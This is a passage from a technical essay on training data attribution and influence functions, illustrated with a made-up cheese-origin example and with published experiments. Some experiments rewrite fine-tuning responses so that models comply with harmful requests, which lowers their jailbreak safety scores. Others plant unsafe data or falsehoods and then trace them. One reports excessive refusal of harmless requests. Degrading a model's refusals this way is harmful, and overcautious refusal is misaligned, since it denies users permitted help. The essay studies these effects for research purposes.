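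The philosopher Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, suggests that people fill this gap with a default. When they ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock, they imagine her standing idly rather than throwing it slightly differently. For a training record, the natural default is that it is absent. The most similar alternative, a record with one unimportant word changed, would be a poor choice because it would teach the model nearly the same thing.

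### Five changes to the false record

Suppose the scores in the cheese example hold exactly for whole records. Then replacing one text with another changes the target by the new text's score minus the old one's. When the target is the whole answer, the false record scores 7, the true record 5 and the sentence about basketball 12. When the target is the contrast between "Canada" and "Italy", they score 2, −2 and 0.

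| Change to the false record | Change in the whole-response target | Change in the contrastive target |
|---|---|---|
| Count it half as much | −3.5 | −1 |
| Remove it | −7 | −2 |
| Count it twice | +7 | +2 |
| Rewrite its ending to name Italy | −2 | −4 |
| Replace it with the sentence about basketball | +5 | −2 |

The false record made the whole answer more probable than it would have been with nothing in the record's place, but less probable than it would have been with the sentence about basketball there.

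Rewriting the ending affects the whole answer less than removal does, because the corrected record still teaches most of what the false one did. Rewriting has twice the effect of removal on the contrastive target, because it replaces a push toward "Canada" with an equal push toward "Italy". A publisher who wants to know what its text contributed would probably ask about removal, while a developer deciding whether to correct the text would ask about rewriting.

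Real effects are linear only over a limited range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, whose force is proportional to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far. An influence score is like the spring's stiffness in that it can be accurate for small changes in the weight of a training record but wrong for removing the record altogether.

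### The change that influence functions approximate

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss. If there is only one minimum, as in many simple statistical models, retraining from scratch with slightly different weights on the training examples leads to the minimum that the formula predicts. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and training could have ended at many other parameter values.

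Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is at 5 when training stops, although the loss is lowest at 8. A researcher gives one record a little extra weight and continues training until the loss stops falling. The parameter ends up at 8.1, but 3 of the 3.1 units of movement come from the additional training, not the extra weight.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, identified a different change that influence functions approximate well in neural networks. They call it the proximal Bregman response. It is the change in the target when the parameters move from their present values to minimize this sum:

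average change in the model's outputs on the training data + ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the present parameters

The number ε is the example's extra weight, as before, and λ sets the penalty for moving the parameters. For a language model, the change in outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities of the next token, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. It is one of the measures called Bregman divergences. "Proximal" refers to staying close to the current parameters.

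When ε is zero, the current parameters already minimize the sum, because every term is zero at those values. The parameter in the example would therefore stay at 5 without the extra weight and move to perhaps 5.1 with it, so any movement is due to the record.

The resulting formula is the same influence function, except that it replaces H with an approximation whose curvature is never negative and adds λ to the curvature in every direction. In the earlier example, a push of strength 1 moved the parameters by 0.1 where the curvature was 10 and by 2 where it was 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the movements become about 0.095 and 1, so the penalty mainly limits movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

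Bae and colleagues found that influence functions matched the proximal Bregman response much better than they matched retraining without the example, so Grosse and colleagues used that response to check their own estimates. Both comparisons change the weight of the same example, but the proximal Bregman response starts from the finished model, while retraining starts over. In retraining, the missing example can alter everything the model learns afterward, and chance differences between runs can also matter. A text that shaped how a model interpreted thousands of later texts could therefore matter a great deal in retraining and still have a low influence score.

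### Rewriting the responses

In several experiments on language models, removing or upweighting the examples with extreme influence scores had little more effect than doing the same to random examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the small difference came from the choice of examples or from what researchers did to them.

They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The target was the average log-probability of 300 short abstentions, such as a statement that there is too little information to say when AI will take over the world. Using this target, they scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They then made one of four changes to a selected set and fine-tuned the model again from the same starting point:

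- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- keeping each prompt but replacing the response with one of 80 general-purpose abstentions
- keeping each prompt but replacing the response with one of 20 statements of willingness to comply

They kept the order of the data fixed, so reshuffling could not account for the results, and made the same changes to random sets of examples. Rewriting the responses as abstentions had the following effect on the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer:

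| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The selected examples beat the random ones in every case, though only narrowly for Gemma's lowest-scoring set. Rewriting the responses to comply reduced abstention. Some of the gain came from excessive caution. Changing Qwen's lowest-scoring examples lowered the share of declined questions that were truly unanswerable from 75 percent to 64 percent.

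Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Trying other weights or changing 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 did not produce a consistent pattern either. But rewriting more examples generally produced a larger shift in the intended direction.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using only OLMo2-7B. On the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark, the model trained on the original data had a safety score of 0.792 (higher is safer).

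| Change | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Rewriting again had much larger effects than reweighting. But rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones, so much of the effect on this benchmark came from the new responses, regardless of which examples received them. The choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where rewriting the highest-scoring examples lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples to refuse also worsened performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests,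 lowering the score from 0.516 to 0.252.

### Why rewriting had more effect

Rewriting a training example introduces a new response with its own influence, which reweighting does not. Luo and colleagues calculated that influence by scoring the rewritten examples while keeping the target gradient and the curvature fixed. Examples that had discouraged abstention encouraged it after rewriting, and their scores changed the most.

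This is the same subtraction as in the cheese example. If rewriting an example changes its score from −3 to 2, the rewrite should raise the target by 5, while removing the example should raise it by only 3. If rewriting another example changes its score from 2 to 3, the target should rise by only 1. That may be why rewriting the lowest-scoring examples worked better in three of the four models. An influence function can therefore estimate the effect of shifting a little weight from one response to another, if the researcher scores both.

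The original scores still helped find suitable prompts. Many of the selected examples involved questions the model could not answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. When the researchers instead chose the prompts that most strongly activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions, rewriting the responses as abstentions added little, probably because many were already abstentions. In OLMo2-1B, choosing prompts with the largest scores regardless of sign worked about as well as using the signed scores. This makes sense because rewriting discards the response that gave the score its sign.

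### Whether the selected examples are causes

Under Woodward's definition, the responses in the 1,600 selected examples are, as a group, a cause of how often the model abstains, because replacing them with abstentions or statements of compliance reliably changes its behavior. This evidence compares the original responses with those replacements, so it does not show that the model would have abstained more or less often without the examples. Deleting the examples tests that, and it had little consistent effect.

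The distinction matters because rewriting a text can have a large effect even if the original had none. Replacing the sentence about basketball with the false record would raise the contrastive target by 2, but that wouldn't mean the sentence about basketball had caused the model to confuse Canada with Italy. Likewise, the random examples that Luo and colleagues rewrote so that they complied may not have caused the model's earlier refusals.

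Their results are therefore better evidence about where to intervene than about where the behavior came from. To explain the model's present behavior, a researcher would need to compare training on the original response with training without it, or with training on another response that might realistically have been in the data. For example, the person who wrote a confident answer to an unanswerable question might have written "I don't know" instead.

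Deleting the selected examples had weak effects, but this doesn't prove that they taught the model nothing. The influence scores may have been inaccurate, or the other 62,400 examples may have taught the same behavior. In the second case, the selected examples could have taught the model to abstain, but it could also have learned to do so without them.

### Several copies of the same text

Near-duplicates show this most clearly. Suppose the training data contain five almost identical copies of the false record. The probability that the model answers "Canada" might depend on the number of copies as follows:

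| Copies in the training data | Probability of "Canada" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 96% |

Removing all five copies lowers the probability by 91 points, but removing any one of them lowers it by only 1 point. The five separate effects add up to just 5 points, so removing the copies one at a time makes it look as if none of them matters much.

Influence functions have the same difficulty, because they add up the scores of individual examples. One reason is that well-learned words have small gradients, which Yu and colleagues tried to correct for. The other copies also increase the curvature in the direction that links the cheese to Canada, so extra weight on one copy moves the parameters less.

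Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has more causes than it needs. Montminy and Russo set such cases aside and acknowledge that their definition of causation would need revising to cover them. Interventionists handle such cases by changing one cause while controlling the others.

In the standard example of a backup cause, one gunman shoots a victim while a second waits, ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died even if the first had not fired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy, which is to hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot and ask what would have happened if the first had not fired either. The victim would then have lived, so the first shot caused the death.

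This remedy does not help with the five copies, because all of them are in the data. Removing one copy while keeping the other four still changes the probability by only 1 point. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) describes another remedy for cases in which both causes act. If one cause is removed, the effect depends on the other. With the other four copies removed, the remaining copy raises the probability of "Canada" from 5 to 60 percent.

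Woodward points out that this assumes a cause acts in the same way whether or not the other one is present. This assumption often fails in training. A copy has little effect if the model has already learned the claim from earlier copies, but it would have a large effect if those were missing. Similarly, some spare genes become active only when the main gene fails. A geneticist can silence the spare and vary the main gene, then silence the main gene and vary the spare. The equivalent for training data is to train models on different combinations of the copies.

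Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, did this on a small scale. They started with 1,000 unique question-and-answer records. For each of 100 other records, they added the original and four copies, each with one token of the answer changed. They then fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of the 1,500 records. They measured one record's influence on another as the average loss on the second record in models trained without the first, minus the average loss in models trained with it.

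The unique records had an average influence on themselves of 1.410, compared with 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers in the duplicated records much more closely, scoring 0.363 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts, against 0.070 for the unique records. A model can therefore have memorized a record's contents even when that single record has a low influence.

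Much of the difference arises because each model was trained on a random half of the data. A model trained without one version of a record still had a 15 in 16 chance of being trained on at least one of the other four. In the cheese example, the effect of the same copy on the same target is 1 point when all the other copies are present, 55 points when none are, and about 13 points when averaged over the possible combinations of other copies.

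Meeus and colleagues identified these groups by comparing how strongly each record in the dataset influenced a given record. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, but for records with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3. In a separate experiment, they used low ratios to find existing near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. Researchers can treat such a group as a single variable and remove all of it, which in the cheese example would reveal the full effect of 91 points.

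## Telling a badly chosen target from a bad estimate

A ranking of training examples can be wrong for two reasons. If the researcher traced a target that differs from the behavior they meant to explain, the ranking has a specification error. If the target is right but the method estimates the influence on it badly, the ranking has an estimation error. A better approximation of the curvature can reduce estimation error but not specification error.

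Either error can occur without the other. In the cheese example, suppose someone wants to know why the model named Canada rather than Italy, so text C, the false record, should rank first. The three texts could get these scores:

| Target | Accurate estimate | Inaccurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Canada" rather than "Italy" | A 0, B 0, C 2 | A 6, B 2, C 4 |
| The whole answer | A 12, B 8, C 7 | A 4.00, B 3.58, C 4.04 |

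The inaccurate estimate for the right target comes from adding the first and third entries of every gradient together to save memory. This mixes the sentence form with the link between this cheese and Canada, so the sentence about basketball ranks first. When the target is the whole answer, the same sentence ranks first even though the scores are exact.

The two errors can also cancel. Dividing the scores for the whole answer by the length of each text's gradient makes them poor estimates of influence on that answer, because it puts C ahead of A. But it also happens to put the false record first. Someone who already suspected that record might conclude that the method works.

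*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses "specification" more broadly, to cover the behavior, the change to the training data and how that change reaches the model. In its controlled experiments, disagreement between an approximate score and a reference score revealed a poor approximation only when both had the same specification. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) likewise argues for separating the quantity to be estimated from the method of estimating it.

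Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and used attribution to find the unsafe examples. When they traced the responses supplied with held-out examples from the same unsafe datasets, the gradient method LESS reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.724 on one dataset and 1.000 on another. Its scores fell to 0.006 and 0.002, about what a random order would give, when they traced the model's own most unsafe responses. Four other gradient methods failed in the same way, so the choice of estimator was not the problem.

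Jiao and colleagues blame noisy gradients in the model's own responses. But the planted examples probably also resembled the held-out ones in format, which would have made them easy to find. The supplied responses were clearly the better target for finding planted data, though they may not have been better for explaining what the model wrote.

### Retraining on random subsets

The standard test of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. It has four steps:

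1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and compute the target.
3. Predict the target for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. It is 1 if they come in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, or 500 models in all. Training that many large models is impractical. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, offers a less compute-intensive substitute that checks whether a method can retrieve training texts that logically imply a made-up fact.

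Suppose someone runs the test on the cheese example with the whole answer as the target, keeping two of the three texts each time. The predictions come from the scores of 12, 8 and 7, and the actual values are invented:

| Texts kept | Predicted value (sum of scores) | Actual log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | −3.1 |
| A and C | 19 | −3.4 |
| B and C | 15 | −5.0 |

The two columns have the same order, so the score is a perfect 1. Yet the model with the highest log-probability is the one trained without the false record, and the sentence about basketball ranks first. The test calculates both the predictions and the actual values from the same target, so changing the target changes both columns. The score therefore measures how well the estimates match the target, but not how well that target represents the behavior.

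The score has other limits. It depends only on order, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. It also tests only sums of individual scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, and a sum can't show that one of five near-identical records matters only when the other four are missing. Random variation between training runs can also lower the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the actual value as the expected value over this variation, but researchers can only estimate that from a limited number of models.

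### An almost exact estimate

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, nearly eliminated estimation error. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the finished model depends only on the weight given to each training example. Their method then works backward step by step through the training run and calculates exactly how fast the target changes with each weight, without approximating the curvature.

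They tested the method by removing a random 1 percent of the training data. For a small image classifier, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20 percent of the data, because even an exact rate of change gives only a straight-line prediction.

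Tracing one target with MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model. For the image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods can handle many targets with little extra computing, whereas MAGIC has to repeat its calculation for each one, so comparing three targets would take as much computing as 9 to 15 training runs. Because influence is linear in the target, two calculations, one for the output and one for the foil, also give the contrastive scores.

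MAGIC also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and ordinary training often does not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and tracing only the later steps, but the method then misses the influence of data used in the first steps.

None of this helps a researcher choose a target. These experiments used the loss on a test example as the target, but the method can be applied to any other smooth quantity.

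### Measuring the behavior itself

To catch a specification error, a researcher has to remove or change the blamed examples, retrain the model, and measure the behavior with something other than the target. For example, Ladhak and colleagues counted invented names in new summaries, and *IF-Guide* and *Concept Influence* used classifiers or another language model to rate new outputs.

Measuring the target in the retrained models as well helps tell a bad target from a bad estimate. Suppose a researcher deletes many sentences like text A and retrains the model. If "Caciocavallo was created in Canada" becomes less probable, as predicted, but the model still writes "Caciocavallo comes from Canada" as often as before, the estimate was good and the target was wrong. If the original sentence does not become less probable either, the estimate was probably bad, or the model learned the same thing from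 other texts.

Jiao and colleagues tested their planted falsehoods by retraining. They used only questions that the original model had answered with the planted falsehood in all five attempts. For each of the 20 terms they had falsified, they removed the 10 training examples that a method ranked highest. They then retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the planted answer:

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
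|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

Some of the fall from 100 percent in these figures probably came from the choice of questions rather than the deletions. The researchers had picked questions that one particular model always got wrong, and a newly trained model would get some of them right anyway. The data also contained roughly 60 false records per term, so about 50 remained even if all 10 deletions were false records. The results include no model retrained on the full data or after random deletions, which would show how much of the fall came from the choice of questions.

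Comparisons between the methods are safer when the gap is large. On the largest model, the dot product left 32.5 percent of the false answers and the cosine left 1.0 percent. Both methods use the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference. But each average covers five rounds of answers from one retrained model, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs, and the gap between 12.4 and 12.7 percent on Pythia-1B means little.

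This experiment also leaves little room for specification error. The answers are a word or two long, so the log-probability of the planted answer and the rate of false answers measure nearly the same thing. The two could differ much more for a response several paragraphs long.

How well a method finds the relevant records may not predict how much the model changes when it is retrained without the records the method ranks highest. On the largest model, activation similarity and gradient cosines each placed about 63 percent of the planted records in their top 50. Yet 20.2 percent of the false answers remained after removing activation similarity's top 10, compared with 1.0 percent for gradient cosines. Park and colleagues found a clearer mismatch with true facts. When they removed the documents that stated a set of facts and fine-tuned a model again, its accuracy on those facts fell by 12 percent.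 Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced it by 34 percent, although TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding documents that stated the facts.

### Twelve methods compared

Different rankings from two methods don't necessarily mean that either estimate is bad. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate text-embedding models and three use shared words. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each task and compared how the methods scored 1,000 random training documents.

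Methods of the same type agreed much better than methods of different types. Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. The researchers also tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same type. The only pairing of different types to exceed 65 percent was word overlap with embeddings.

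Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings correlate weakly. Their test is more lenient than that conclusion suggests, because it fits a separate rule for each test example and allows the rule to reverse the order. A method that put 75 percent of document pairs in the opposite order from another method would therefore count as 75 percent accurate. If two methods agree on some test examples and reverse each other on others, their average correlation can be near zero while this accuracy stays high.

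The four gradient methods all trace the loss on the same test example, so the target cannot explain their differences. On a general instruction dataset, the gradients used in LESS predicted the order given by an influence function only 56 percent of the time. On the other tasks, the figure was 11 to 20 points higher. Some of this disagreement arises because a gradient product without curvature estimates the effect of a single training step, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of training to a new minimum.

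The other eight methods measure similarity and have no target of this kind, so it makes little sense to call their disagreement with the gradient methods an estimation error. The comparison also involved no retraining and never varied the target, so it cannot establish which ranking was right. *Concept Influence* instead kept the estimator fixed and changed the target, and the rankings also changed considerably.

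### Differences between training runs

In distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the target as random across training runs. They can then measure the effect of removing an example as the change in the target's average or spread, or as the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

These measures can pick out different training data as important. In experiments with two small networks, researchers ranked random subsets of the training data by how much each one mattered under each measure. The top 10 percent by average and the top 10 percent by Wasserstein distance shared about half their subsets (47 percent for one network and 54 percent for the other). The top 10 percent by average and the top 10 percent by spread shared only 8 and 11 percent, about what would be expected by chance.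 The linear datamodeling score tests only the average.

Randomness in training can also make a good estimate look bad. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared predictions for removing a single example with the results of individual training runs and found a correlation close to zero. The correlation approached 90 percent when they averaged over hundreds of runs, because the effect of one example was real but tiny compared with the differences between runs.

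Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids this problem by fixing the random choices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that training can still amplify small changes, and that removing an example may shift later ones into different batches. MAGIC avoids the shift by giving an example zero weight instead of removing it, and the amplification by requiring smooth training. Fixing the random choices suits someone explaining an answer from a particular model, but a developer about to train a new model needs to know what usually happens across training runs.

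In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) define influence as how easily one can tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. They imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both removals have the same average effect, but a developer should remove the first example if training only once, and the second if training many models and keeping the best.

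They also found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK selected different examples when the order of the training data changed. In one small network, swapping two images of the digit 1 in the training order sharply lowered the score of the image moved later.

A researcher who changes the target and gets a different list needs to know how much the list would have changed anyway. Suppose that, for the same target, the top-100 lists from two training runs share 60 texts. If the lists for two different targets on the same model share only 20, the change of target probably had a real effect, but if they share 55, the difference could be noise. Comparing several pairs of runs gives a better idea of the normal variation than comparing one.

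### A procedure for checking a ranking

These tests can be combined into a procedure that other people can check:

1. Write the question as "this rather than that", for example "Why did the model name Canada rather than Italy?" Before looking at any ranking, decide how to measure the behavior, such as the share of 100 differently worded questions to which the model answers "Canada".
2. Compute the scores under two or three targets with the same estimator. For the cheese, these could be the whole answer, the contrast with "Italy" and the contrast with "an unknown place".
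3. Report how many of the top 100 texts each pair of targets has in common, next to the overlap between training runs for a single target. If there is only one training run, say so, because small differences between the lists may then be noise.
4. Where possible, remove the top texts from each list and retrain several times, and do the same with an equal number of random texts. Report both the target and the behavior for every retrained model.
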